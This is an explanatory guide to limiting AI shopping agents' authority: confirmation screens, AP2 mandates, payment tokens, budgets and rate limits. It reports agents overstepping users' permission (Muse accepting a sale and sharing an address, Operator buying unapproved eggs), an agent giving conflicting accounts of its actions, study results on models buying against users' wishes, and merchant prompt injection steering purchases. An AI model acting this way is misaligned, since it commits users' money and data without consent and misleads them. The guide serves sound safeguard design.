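| The task, once | 1 | 1 | Dishes, prices and the later Fridays |
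| Each order | 12 | 48 | The total |
| A complete list | 1 | 4 | One wrong line among twelve |
| Orders above $100 | 0 | 0 | Everything |

Approving the task once is the least work for the user. It works well when the user already knows every detail of the order, as with Neil Agarwal's tea at 5 pm. It is a poor fit for the team lunch, because the manager would agree before the agent has picked a dish or seen a price. If the agent has read "on Friday" as every Friday, her one "yes" also becomes a standing permission, which lets the agent act repeatedly without asking again.

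If the user must approve each order, she can check each restaurant's order separately. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Meta says Muse, the personal agent it launched in September 2026, needs separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a payment method. This works well for one vendor, but with twelve, the manager sees a series of reasonable $60 orders and has to add up the $720 herself. If the agent places each order as soon as she approves it, and she notices a wrong address at the seventh prompt, six restaurants may already be preparing food for the wrong building. The agent could wait for all twelve answers before ordering anything, but it could then just as easily show her all the orders in one list.

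A complete list shows her the number of orders, the total and any duplicates while she can still cancel everything for free. But the list can go out of date. A Swiggy cart holds food from only one restaurant, so the agent would have to fill and price twelve carts, then refill each one after she approves. If a refilled cart costs more or a dish has sold out, the agent should ask her again about that order only.

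A threshold spares the user a prompt for every coffee. But if the agent applies a $100 threshold to each order, the whole $720 lunch goes through without a question. The threshold has to apply to everything that follows from one instruction. For this office, the agent might ask whenever an instruction will cost more than $100 in total, involves more than one vendor, or repeats. (A spending cap is a different safeguard, because it stops the agent even if the user has approved the order.)

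For the team lunch, the complete list is the best of the four choices. It takes one prompt a week, and it is the only option that shows the manager the total before any restaurant starts cooking.

### A confirmation for the twelve-restaurant lunch

A list helps only if it includes whatever could surprise the manager. The confirmation for Friday 4 December 2026 could read as follows (the restaurants are invented).

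| Item | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| Orders and total | 12 orders from 12 restaurants, 36 meals. **$720** including delivery and tips. |
| Repeats | No. This Friday only. |
| Restaurants and quantities | Biryani house, 4 meals, $76. Noodle bar, 3, $57. Taco counter, 5, $85. Salad bar, 2, $36. Sushi shop, 3, $81. Burger place, 4, $72. Pizzeria, 3, $54. Falafel stand, 2, $30. Curry house, 3, $60. Sandwich shop, 3, $45. Korean grill, 2, $58. Steakhouse, 2, $66. Tap a restaurant to see the dishes. |
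| Delivery | 12:15 to 12:45, third-floor reception, at your office address. |
| Personal data shared | Your name, mobile number and office address go to all 12 restaurants and their couriers. One colleague's nut allergy goes to the curry house. |
| Last time to cancel | Friday at 10:30, when the agent sends the orders. Cancelling is free until then. Afterwards you may have to pay in full. |
| Your choices | Approve all 12. Change or remove some. Cancel everything. |

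The line on repeat orders matters most because the manager is least likely to have thought about them. If the agent had misread her, it would read "Every Friday until you stop it, $2,880 in December". The fourth of those Fridays is Christmas Day, when the office would be empty and 36 meals would still be delivered.

The agent can offer a time limit for cancelling only because it holds the orders until 10:30. If it ordered as soon as she pressed "approve", the accurate wording would be "You may not be able to cancel", since a restaurant can accept within a minute. But holding orders gives the restaurants less notice, and a dish may sell out in the meantime.

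The ordinary program around the model should fill in the numbers, names and address directly from the carts. A language model that writes the summary from memory may get details wrong, invent an order or leave one out of a list of twelve. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!*, a Reuters report, describes Meta employees whose Muse sent them messages about product orders they had not placed. Meta said many of the messages staff had flagged were hallucinations, meaning false statements the model had made up.

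### What Matt Robb allowed and what Muse agreed

The personal-data line is worth having even for an office lunch, because an address caused much of the trouble in one of the best-documented cases of an agent going further than its user expected. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings in late September 2026, including a Logitech keyboard listed at CA$15.

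During setup, Muse asked Robb for permission to message interested buyers, either once or permanently. He chose "Allow Always", according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, a Czech account of the case. The messages followed a template that included the pickup address Robb had entered. He still expected Muse to check with him before accepting an offer.

Muse accepted a low offer without checking, sent the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup between 8 and 10 pm. The buyer drove 30 minutes to get there, according to TechRadar's *You gotta never do that again*. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* gives the times from Robb's screenshots. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't available. At 9:38 he left without the keyboard and gave Robb a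 negative rating. Muse apologised to him from Robb's account and offered to try again another day.

David Singleton of the Muse team first wrote that in similar reported cases Muse had followed direct instructions and "correctly asked for permission" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*). Robb replied that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there. He then went through the records with Meta's team and found that he had granted a permanent permission. According to SMARTmania, Meta later said its check had found no breach of its privacy rules, and Robb said the company had promised to explain the permission more clearly. Meta admitted an error over another item, for which Muse had apparently suggested that Robb would take $100 less than his stated minimum.

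Robb's complaint and Meta's finding can both be right, because he had allowed Muse to send messages but had not approved this sale to this buyer. Mint describes this as the gap between permission for a task and approval of an action. Permission for a task covers a kind of activity and can last indefinitely, while a commitment to a third party is a promise about a particular price, place and time that someone else will act on. The buyer made the trip even though he had no say in Robb's settings and couldn't reliably tell which messages came from software. Robb has since suggested that Meta label such messages "Sent By Muse".

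Ordering agents face the same problem when they email or telephone a vendor. An agent can use the same message tool for "Do you have a table for six on Saturday?" and "Yes, we'll take it", so a user who permits the tool to let the agent ask has also permitted it to accept. A separate approval rule for purchases may not cover the acceptance, because a table booking often involves no payment.

A developer could let the agent send fixed enquiry templates freely and hold every other message until the user approves it. The templates should not contain an address or the acceptance of an offer. This rule will annoy users who wanted the agent to haggle for them. Holding only messages that contain an acceptance would interrupt them less, but the software would have to recognise acceptances in ordinary speech and could easily miss one like "see you at eight".

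### How far people would let an agent go

After the failed pickup, Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him, and Muse said it would comply. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), by Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan of ZOZO Research in Tokyo, examines whether a model follows such a rule and when people want an agent to check with them. It argues that an agent may know exactly what a shopper likes and still lack permission to buy it.

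The researchers built their test cases around shoppers' recurring concerns in real Amazon reviews, such as whether shoes fit. A second set used concerns from Booking.com hotel reviews. Each case began with an item that suited the shopper, information that settled the concern, a normal price, a right of return and enough stock. The researchers then changed one thing at a time, such as removing the evidence about fit or making the sale final, while keeping the product and the request the same. Some other cases combined two or more problems.

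The models received a description of the product and the shopper, then chose an action. The options ranged from recommending the item to buying it, and also included asking the user, looking for more information and stopping. The main prompt said that the user had delegated the purchase and didn't want interruptions unless truly necessary. To test the effect of wording, the researchers also tried five standing instructions, ranging from "buy only if certain, else ask" to "just buy the best match".

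The human line comes from fifteen people who played the shopper and chose the furthest step they would allow without a further check: don't buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. One person judged all 270 cases and the other fourteen judged 60 each, which gave 1,110 judgments. Two of the fifteen are among the paper's authors, but both finished labelling before seeing any results, and leaving them out did not change the main findings.

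Even in the all-favourable case, people withheld automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgments, and in 33 of those they asked for confirmation. The paper also cites an Accenture survey of 25,590 people, as reported in a trade-news article. In that survey, 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone.

The sixteen models bought automatically much more often than the annotators wanted. The next table shows the share of cases in which a model bought automatically even though the annotator had not allowed it. In the last column, the model also had a short list of rules that the researchers had derived from that annotator's judgments, such as "confirm first when non-returnable".

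| Model | Bought anyway, main prompt | Bought anyway, with the annotator's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 51% | 24% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 52% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 30% |
| Qwen3 235B | 56% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 61% | 19% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 73% | 35% |
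| GPT-5 mini | 74% | 20% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84% | 37% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 43% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 87% | 48% |

The rules helped every model, but none asked every time it should have. The rules also made the models more hesitant about purchases the annotators would have allowed: they missed 36% of these, up from 15%. A rule like Robb's reduces the risk but is not enough on its own. Suppose an agent matched the best result, skipping the question 11% of the time, independently for each order. If it placed twelve orders that the user would have wanted to be asked about, the chance of at least one unapproved order would be 1 − 0.89¹² ≈ 75%. The test cases were deliberately awkward, so real rates may well be lower.

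How the models reacted depended on what was wrong:

- When the evidence was missing or contradictory, every model held back under the most cautious instruction. Under the most permissive one, the models together still held back in 60% of fashion cases. The larger Gemini and GPT-5 models almost always did, and some of the small ones almost never.
- In 60% of the purchases made on weak evidence, the model itself had reported that the evidence was missing or contradictory, and bought anyway.
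- Final sales worried the models far less than they should have. Under the most permissive instruction, they held back from only 17% of final-sale clothes and 10% of non-refundable hotel rooms. A cooked lunch is hard to return too.
- An explicit price limit worked very well. Under permissive instructions the models bought at almost any price below the shopper's limit, but when the price was 20% above it they went ahead in only 0.4% of cases.

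The result for price limits supports using thresholds, but it covers only one item at a time. The twelve lunches could each stay under a limit that their total exceeds. Muse's handling of Robb's minimum suggests that stated limits can fail in real negotiations.

Under the main prompt, the models asked for confirmation in 4% of cases, whereas the annotators chose "confirm first" in half. This is partly because the prompt discouraged interruptions. But many users would give their agent a similar instruction, probably without meaning to authorize every purchase.

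The annotators also disagreed with one another. Their agreement score was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The disagreement seems partly systematic, because a simple statistical model could partly predict a person's judgments from their judgments on other cases. Given 30 to 40 of a person's judgments, the model correctly predicted whether they would allow automatic purchase in a median of 79% of test cases. For the one annotator who judged everything, a model trained on clothes did badly on hotels, and vice versa. An agent therefore probably can't rely on what it learns about a person's preferences in one category when it buys in another.

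The study has important limits. The annotators came from the authors' own network, imagined being someone else and risked no money. None judged the same case twice, so some of the disagreement may reflect inconsistency in individual annotators' judgments. The models answered a single prompt about a single item, and none of the sixteen was a Claude model. The study didn't test an instruction that led to orders at several vendors, where people might be even more cautious. The safest findings to apply to such orders seem to be that most people want the agent to ask and that a model told not to bother them often won't ask.

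### Approving without reading

A confirmation only helps if the user reads it. After Matt Smith ended up with 72 eggs, the agent wrote that it had put four cartons "in the cart you checked out", according to Landymore. If that is right, a person approved the order without catching the mistake. When Smith demanded a reason, the agent first suggested that it had misread his list, then said it had added the eggs for no reason. These conflicting explanations make the agent's account of its own actions unreliable, so its claim about the checkout may also be wrong.

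A user can easily overlook a line of eggs in a full grocery cart, because the cart lists what the agent chose and the user has to remember what they asked for and spot the difference. Twelve separate prompts make this harder because the first several will probably be fine, and by the eighth the manager has little reason to expect a problem. Shimizu and colleagues cite work by Emre Turan to support the point that frequent confirmation wears people out.

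The share of wrong orders that users approve is a useful measure of how often they approve without reading. Neither a single order nor a high overall approval rate shows this. Suppose an agent asks for confirmation 100 times and gets two orders wrong. A careful user approves 98 and a careless one approves all 100, so their approval rates are almost the same even though only the careful user caught the mistakes. A provider could measure the share of wrong orders approved in a trial, with users who have agreed to take part, by planting a wrong address or an extra item in some confirmations, blocking those orders and counting the approvals.

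One solution is to ask the user less often and include more in each request. A single list can replace twelve prompts, but mistakes are harder to spot in a longer list, so the program should put anything unexpected first. Smith's list would have begun with "Not on your list: eggs, 4 cartons of 18". For a lunch the manager has ordered before, the list could begin with "Same as last Friday, except that the steakhouse is new and the total is $90 higher".

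Users could also write their own rules in advance and skip most prompts. Shimizu and colleagues summarise a study by Ting Yan, which found that rules people wrote themselves protected them less well than approving each action. Such rules may still help decide when the agent must ask, but they look like a weak replacement for asking.

Software can also select which purchases the user must confirm. Shimizu and colleagues tested a second, cheaper model that checked only whether the product information settled the shopper's concern. If it didn't, the user was asked to confirm the purchase. This check stopped every purchase based on weak evidence when applied to the decisions the sixteen models had already made. Under the most permissive instruction, it produced 181 confirmation requests, compared with 657 if the user had been asked every time. Using the shopping model's own assessment of the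 evidence instead caught only 60% of the purchases based on weak evidence.

Those results come from short, tidy product descriptions in which the researchers had created the gaps in the evidence themselves, so the check may do worse on a real shop's pages. It also looks only for missing evidence, so it would let through a second lunch from the same restaurant if the evidence about the food was excellent.

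### Making the agent wait for the answer

A confirmation screen protects the user only if the agent cannot order without showing it. In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler without his approval. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* had described an agent "trained to" hand control to the user for logins and payment details. According to Fowler's account in the AI Incident Database, he had given Operator his logins for grocery delivery services, which also gave it access to the cards he had saved there. Paying with a saved card requires no new payment details, so Operator may never have reached a step where it should have handed over control.

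OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", and promised stricter requirements. Operator is old by now, and newer models may well skip confirmations less often. But although training makes a model likely to ask, it does not stop the purchase when the model fails to ask.

The program around the model can stop it. For the twelve lunches it would work like this:

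1. The agent fills and prices the carts. The program has not yet made the ordering tool available.
2. The program builds the confirmation from the cart data and shows it to the manager on a screen that the model can't operate.
3. When she approves, the program saves the list: restaurants, dishes, prices, address and date.
4. Each time the model tries to place an order, the program compares the cart with the saved list. If they match, it sends the order and crosses off that line.
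5. If anything differs, it sends nothing and asks her about the difference.

Whitford's burger tool was a simple version of this, because it failed unless he had switched payments on at the server. Some newer payment protocols store the user's approval in a signed record, called a mandate, that other companies can also check.

This method works best where ordering is a distinct tool call, as on Swiggy. On a website, buying is one click among many, and the program has to recognise the button that places the order on a page it may never have seen. Keeping saved cards and logged-in shopping accounts out of the agent's browser is safer, because the user then has to take over to pay. On the phone, the agent commits to an order by speaking, and the restaurant has heard the commitment by the time software recognises it. Restricting the agent to enquiries until the user approves avoids this, but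 placing the order then takes a second call.

To check whether confirmations are working, the program should count orders with no matching approval and record how long users take to answer. The count should be zero, and even one such order means that the agent has found a way around the check. If the manager approves twelve restaurants and $720 in two seconds, she almost certainly hasn't read the list. The program could then ask her to type the total before it sends anything, but it should do this only for large orders, or she will learn to type without reading too.

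## Giving the agent limited authority to buy

When the office manager approves her twelve lunches, only the program around the model checks the orders against what she approved. The restaurants and the payment company receive orders that look the same whether she approved them or not. Several newer schemes give the agent limited authority to buy, in a form that these companies can also check.

### When an old login permits a new purchase

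Suppose the manager connects her agent to a delivery platform on 1 December and orders a lunch. On 14 December she writes, "Find somewhere for Friday, but don't order yet." The agent still has an access token from her earlier login. Swiggy, for example, lets an agent renew its token for 30 days, and the token covers ordering as well as searching. If the model misreads her message and places an order, the platform has no reason to refuse it, because it receives a valid token, a full cart and a saved address.

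*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a shirt under $30 and tells the agent not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. Only the agent provider received the instruction not to buy, and the purchase request doesn't include it, so the retailer can't enforce it.

Luitel proposes that the provider turn each request into a list of limits, show it to the user, sign it and make it available to the retailer. For the shirt, the limits would let the agent search for 15 minutes but not buy anything or give another agent authority to buy. The retailer would check the limits at checkout and block the order even though the token allows it.

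A platform could remove much of the risk more simply by issuing separate tokens for searching and buying. An agent that holds only a search token can't order by mistake. It will need authority to buy once the user wants to order, but a token that works at every restaurant for 30 days grants far more authority than the agent needs to order one lunch.

### How AP2 records an approved purchase

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open set of rules for payments that agents make. Google announced it in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The protocol is still developing. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes login standards, said in April 2026 that it would draw on AP2 for a common standard (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

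AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised the agent to buy, and on what conditions. A digital signature lets the recipient check who signed a record and whether anyone has changed it since. Older accounts describe three mandates, for the intent, the cart and the payment, but the current version, 0.2, has two. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate covers how much it may pay, to whom and by what means.

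Suppose the manager is at her desk and wants four biryanis for $76 from a restaurant that supports AP2. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the restaurant returns a signed copy with the dishes and the price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates. Each contains a hash of the signed cart, which is a short code that a program calculates from a document. If anyone changes a dish or a price, the code no longer matches, so nobody can attach the approval to a different cart.
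3. A "trusted surface" shows her the mandates. This is a screen that ordinary code controls, with no language model involved. Once she approves, it signs both.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, the company that supplies her payment details, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks it, sometimes together with the card network, and returns a payment token for this purchase.
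5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the restaurant. The restaurant compares the mandate with its cart and asks its payment processor to take the money.
6. The processor checks that the token belongs to this cart. The restaurant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows the signature in step 3 to come from either the user's own key or the agent provider's, once she has approved. If the provider signs for her, the other companies have to trust it. The provider must keep its signing key out of the agent's reach, or the agent can approve its own purchases with signatures that still look correct.

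### What changes when the user is away

If the manager wants the agent to buy something later, she has no finished cart to approve, so she signs limits instead. In AP2, a mandate is "open" while it contains only limits and "closed" once it refers to a particular cart.

On Wednesday she might sign a pair of open mandates that let the agent buy Friday's biryanis from either of two restaurants for at most $80. On Friday the agent finds a suitable cart and signs the closed mandates with its private key. The open mandates include the matching public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the private key.

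| | User present | User away |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The finished cart and its payment | Limits on what the agent may buy and pay |
| Who signs the limits | Nobody, as there are none | The user, or the agent provider for her |
| Who signs the final purchase | The user, or the agent provider for her | The agent |
| What the restaurant checks | That the mandate matches its cart | The same, and that the cart meets the limits on vendors and items |
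| What the credential provider checks | The payment mandate | The same, and that the payment meets the limits on it |

The user can limit the amount, the payees, the payment methods and the dates, and add a budget and a schedule for repeat payments. A company that encounters a limit it doesn't recognise must treat the check as failed. It can then ask for the user to return and approve the finished cart.

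The agent drafts these limits, so it can introduce a mistake before anyone signs. If it reads "on Friday" as every Friday, it will draft a weekly payment mandate, perhaps with a maximum of four payments. If the manager signs without noticing, every company will enforce the mistaken mandate as signed. But the mistake now appears in a field that the trusted surface can show at the top of the screen.

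AP2 would also have helped with the request of 14 December. A merchant that follows it must receive a suitable checkout mandate before completing a sale, and an agent told only to search would have none. This protects the user only at merchants that require a mandate. If the platform still accepts her old access token, the agent can order that way. AP2 also covers only payments, so an agent could book three tables without a payment mandate if no deposit was required.

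AP2 doesn't suit the team lunch well. An agent can't split one approved list of items across several checkouts, so if the manager wants to fix the dishes in advance, she seems to need twelve open checkout mandates. Each open payment mandate refers to a single open checkout mandate, so she would also need twelve payment mandates, and spending under one wouldn't count toward the budgets in the others. AP2 warns that any future version that allows an agent to split a list will have to deal with duplicate orders.

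She could perhaps sign one broader pair that names all twelve restaurants and sets a total of $720 but leaves the dishes to the agent. The documentation doesn't work through such a case. For now, she may have to choose between controlling the dishes and controlling the total.

### Forty orders at $50 each

Suppose the manager goes on holiday and lets the agent buy thank-you gifts for clients, for up to $50 an order. The agent buys from 40 shops and spends $2,000. Each order is within the limit, so no check fails. She may have had four clients in mind, but she never limited the number of orders.

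In AP2 an open mandate normally covers one purchase. To spend $2,000 at $50 a time, the agent needs either 40 mandates or one that allows repeated use. The user can add a total budget and a maximum number of payments to a reusable mandate, but AP2's *Payment Mandate* makes the maximum number optional. The table shows the effect of different limits if the agent can reach 40 shops.

| What the user allows | Most the agent can spend |
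|---|---|
| $50 per order, one order per shop | $2,000 |
| The same, with at most ten orders | $500 |
| The same, with a total budget of $200 | $200 |
| Four mandates, each with a $200 budget | $800 |
| $200 per shop, with no overall total | $8,000 |

The last row is the one to watch for, because a limit of $200 per shop sounds cautious.

A total budget also needs someone to add up the spending. The shops can't do this because each one knows only its own sale. To protect the user's privacy, AP2 also hides limits from shops they don't concern. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that when agents deal with each other across companies, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach.

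AP2 requires the credential provider, and the card network if there is one, to check a payment against all of its limits. It explains that checking a budget requires a record of earlier spending. The credential provider presumably keeps this record, but AP2 doesn't say who must. If a mandate allows two payment methods from different providers, each provider might see only the spending that goes through it, so a $200 budget could let $400 through.

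Even the rule that a mandate covers one purchase depends heavily on ordinary code in the agent to enforce it. AP2 forbids the agent to use an open mandate again unless it has received a signed rejection of the first attempt. The credential provider, the network and the payment processor may reject a second use, but AP2 doesn't require them to. A bug in the agent's code could therefore make a single-use mandate reusable, so a developer should ask the payment provider whether it would refuse the second payment.

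Farigate sells a gate that checks AP2 mandates before a payment goes ahead. According to Farigate's *What your agent platform must present*, the gate records budgets and repeat-payment limits as evidence but doesn't yet enforce them across payments. A fifth $50 order could therefore go through despite a signed $200 budget, unless another company tracks the total.

Dakota, a payment provider with its own form of mandate, tracks the total itself. It offers caps for each payee and caps across all payees, and it reports how much of each remains. It advises developers to check the remaining amount before they schedule a payment. Otherwise they may not learn that the budget has run out until days later, when Dakota refuses the payment on its due date. Dakota also requires a cap across all payees when a customer changes which type of payee the agent may pay (Dakota).

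### Comparing payment tokens and mandates

Someone choosing between schemes can compare them on five limits. AP2 covers each of them to some degree.

| Limit | In AP2 | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | A range for each payment, and an optional budget | One very expensive order |
| Vendor | A list of allowed merchants and payees | An order from any shop the model picks |
| Expiry | An end time, which should be as early as the task allows | An order weeks after the user stopped wanting it |
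| Number of uses | One, or a schedule with an optional maximum | Forty orders instead of four |
| Revocation | The agent should offer a way to manage active mandates | An order after the user has changed her mind |

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, instead sets out how an agent and a seller exchange checkout details while the seller keeps its own systems and payment processing, as Sfiris describes it. The agent pays with a delegated payment token, which replaces the user's card details and gives limited permission to charge the card.

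At its strictest, such a token might allow one charge of at most $50 at one shop, expire within the hour, and let the user cancel it at any time. This protects very well against a dishonest shop but does very little about the 40 gifts, because the agent can ask for 40 tokens and use each one correctly. Only the company that issues the tokens, or the agent's own program, can add them up and refuse the fifth.

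Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is much closer to AP2. Mastercard developed it with Google to let users authorise and control an agent's actions. The FIDO Alliance says that Verifiable Intent works with AP2, and is using both as starting points for its standard. A buyer considering Verifiable Intent should ask for the same five limits and, above all, ask who keeps the running total, because AP2 doesn't specify this and compatibility with it therefore doesn't settle the question.

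### Nine pizzas paid for from a bank account

A bank is well placed to keep the total, because every payment from an account passes through it, whichever shop receives the money. TechRadar's *This is possibly the last Black Friday as we know it* reports that, in a UK trial by Lloyds Bank and the payment company TrueLayer, an AI agent belonging to the pizza chain Papa John's took an order for nine mini margherita pizzas and paid for it from a customer's bank account without a card.

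The customer described the occasion and the group's dietary needs. The agent suggested what to buy, the group confirmed the order, and the agent requested the payment. It could request payments only within per-transaction and monthly limits, and it never received the customer's banking password. The trial took place in a test programme run by the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator. TrueLayer had earlier built a prototype that let customers set up a recurring mandate for future purchases.

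Limits at the bank have an advantage over limits in the agent's instructions because the model can't override them. If the model misreads a request or loses track of earlier orders, the bank can still refuse the payment.

It is less clear whether the monthly limit applied to each merchant separately or to all of them together. TechRadar also describes the spending limit as one that the agent can't exceed "for each merchant". If each merchant has its own monthly limit, the total grows with the number of merchants, as it did with the gifts. A limit of £100 a month would then allow £1,200 across twelve restaurants. The trial order went to a single merchant through that merchant's own agent, so it couldn't show how the limits work when one instruction leads to orders with many merchants.

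People had also confirmed the order before the agent paid, so we can infer little from the nine pizzas about what would happen if it shopped alone. A bank can total only the money that leaves its own accounts, so it would miss a lunch charged to another bank's credit card or a table booked without a deposit.

### When the limit falls during a negotiation

A limit can also become outdated between the time the user signs it and the time the agent uses it. Suppose a company signs a mandate that lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on conference catering until 5 pm. At 2 pm, while the agent is negotiating with a caterer, the finance director cuts the limit to $10,000. At 2:05 the caterer offers to do the job for $16,000, and the agent accepts under the original mandate. The caterer checks the signature, the expiry time and the $20,000 limit, and finds nothing wrong. The company is now committed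 to spending $6,000 more than its new limit.

The agent's permission had become stale because it was still formally valid after the company had changed its mind. Sending the model the new limit may not be enough, because the old mandate still works if the model fails to apply the new limit or receives it late. If the company cancels the mandate without updating the model, the agent may go on promising $16,000, and the caterer may turn down other work before it discovers that the payment won't go through.

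AP2's main protection here is that mandates expire quickly. The sample mandates in its documentation last one hour, but even that can be too long. If the company had signed a one-hour mandate at 1:30, the agent could still have used it at 2:05. Standing requests need much longer mandates. A mandate for four weekly lunches has to last at least 21 days, and the user may well change her mind in that time.

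AP2's core specification doesn't explain how a user can withdraw a signed mandate. The accompanying guidance says that the agent should offer a way to manage active mandates and should notify the user even when it acts alone. Removing a mandate from the agent's store works if the agent's software works correctly. But when the caterer receives a mandate, it has no standard way to check whether the company has since withdrawn it.

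A better safeguard is to check the current limit immediately before committing to an order. Sfiris built a prototype merchant system that does this. In seven simulated cases, after the system approved an action, Sfiris changed a relevant fact, such as the price, the stock or the agent's spending authority. The system required a new decision before proceeding in all seven. When Sfiris switched off the second check, the outdated approval went through. These were small simulations with invented data, so they show that the logic works but not how it would perform in a busy shop.

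A final check needs an up-to-date limit to compare against. In the catering case, the company or its payment provider would have to store the $10,000 figure and answer the caterer's system within seconds. If neither responds, the safe choice is to hold the order, although an outage at the payment provider could then stop legitimate purchases too.

Replacing a mandate can also lead to overspending if the count starts again from zero. Suppose the agent had already spent $12,000 on other catering when the director cut the limit from $20,000 to $10,000. If the company cancels the old mandate and issues a new one for $10,000, the agent can spend another $10,000. That would bring the total to $22,000, more than the original limit.

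Dakota had this flaw because its customers could change a limit only by cancelling the mandate and creating another, which gave the agent a new budget. Dakota now lets them amend a mandate without resetting the amount already spent. If an agent has spent 9,000 of a monthly limit of 10,000 and the customer raises the limit to 20,000, the agent has 11,000 left.

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) applies a similar rule across several permissions. Its design is mainly for agents that acquire resources such as cloud servers and login credentials. The system counts related permissions together, so an agent can't get around a limit by obtaining a new permission. It also rechecks that a permission is still current when the agent uses it. In formal tests, the rules accepted all 20 legitimate sequences of actions and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The proofs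 assume that every action passes through the system, but an agent that also holds a saved card could bypass it.

None of this undoes an order that the vendor has already accepted. Revocation stops only later purchases, so the company should withdraw the old authority before issuing the new one. It can detect stale permissions by comparing the time of each order with the time of the last change to the limit. This comparison would reveal the problem with the $16,000 order at 2:05, which would look normal in a list of payments with valid mandates.

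### A valid signature on a bad choice

Limits on authority control whether the agent may buy something, but not how it chooses what to buy. Much of what the agent reads while choosing comes from merchants, who can write product text that a language model treats as an instruction. This is called prompt injection.

Signed mandates don't prevent prompt injection. Sfiris cites experiments on shopping agents with AP2-style mandates, in which the signatures did not protect the model's reasoning from malicious product text. According to its documentation, AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, and it relies on the limits on the agent's authority to keep the damage small.

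Under the biryani mandate, with its $80 limit, text on one restaurant's menu could push the agent towards a $79 banquet when the manager wanted the $76 order. Every check would succeed, because the restaurant offered the banquet, the agent signed for it, and the price is within the limit. She pays $3 more and gets the wrong lunch. If she had signed a $500 limit to save herself trouble, the same trick could cost her far more. If the mandate allows repeated use without a budget, as with the gifts, the text could influence many orders before she checks.

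A list of acceptable dishes would have stopped the banquet, so tight limits on items help more than a price limit alone. Having the user present helps less than one might expect, because the user sees the cart the agent chose but usually not the cheaper or better options it passed over.

In *SoK*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed research, protocol documents and incident reports on agents that handle money, and concluded that current payment protocols leave gaps in authorisation. They identified twelve ways a failure in one part of such a system can cause harm in another, for example when manipulated text leads to an unauthorised payment. They focus on blockchain payments and describe AP2 as it stood in early 2026, so some of their criticism may not apply to version 0.2. But their broader point, that a check on the payment can't repair a decision that went wrong earlier, still holds.

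A steered purchase is also hard to find afterwards, because the records will all be consistent. Possible signs are a run of orders just below the limit, or a merchant that is chosen far more often than its prices and reviews would explain. The agent provider can check for steering by having the agent repeat a sample of past choices without the merchants' descriptions, using only prices, ratings and delivery times. If the agent picks a different merchant most of the time, the descriptions probably had too much influence.

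## Limiting the number, speed and total cost of orders

The agent that bought forty gifts at $50 each could spend $2,000 without breaking a limit, because the office manager had capped the price of each gift but not the number of orders or their total cost. A developer can cap both in the ordinary program around the model. These caps should be in one piece of code that every order must pass through, whichever vendor it goes to and whichever part of the agent sends it. This order gate tracks the number and total cost of orders and rejects any order that would exceed a cap.

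### Slowing the agent down with a token bucket

A rate limit caps how many actions the agent can take in a given time. One common design is the token bucket, whose tokens are just counters and have nothing to do with access tokens or payment tokens. The bucket holds at most b tokens. Each order uses one, and when the bucket is empty the agent has to wait. New tokens arrive at a steady rate r until the bucket is full again. In any period of length t, the agent can place at most

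b + rt

orders: the b tokens it may have saved up, plus the rt that arrive in the meantime.

With b = 3 and a new token every ten minutes, the agent can place 3 + 6 = 9 orders in an hour. In a day it can place 3 + 144 = 147, which at $60 each would cost $8,820. A token bucket therefore doesn't protect against an agent that runs unnoticed for a long time, but it does give the user time to react. If she notices a problem and stops the agent after half an hour, it will have placed at most six orders.

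If the limit is in the code that connects to each vendor, a developer can easily give each vendor its own bucket by accident. With 40 vendors, the agent can then place 40 × 9 = 360 orders in the first hour without exceeding any bucket's limit. Five sub-agents that each have their own set of 40 buckets could place 1,800. The order gate therefore has to keep one count for all of the user's orders. A vendor's own limit can't replace this count because the vendor counts only the orders it receives.

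A strict limit can also disrupt orders the user wants. If the agent starts sending the twelve approved lunch orders at 10:30 with b = 3, three go out at once and the other nine follow at ten-minute intervals. The last restaurant gets its order at noon, 15 minutes before the delivery window opens. The gate could instead allow a burst of twelve for a list the manager has approved and keep the lower limit for everything else.

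### Ten sub-agents and one budget

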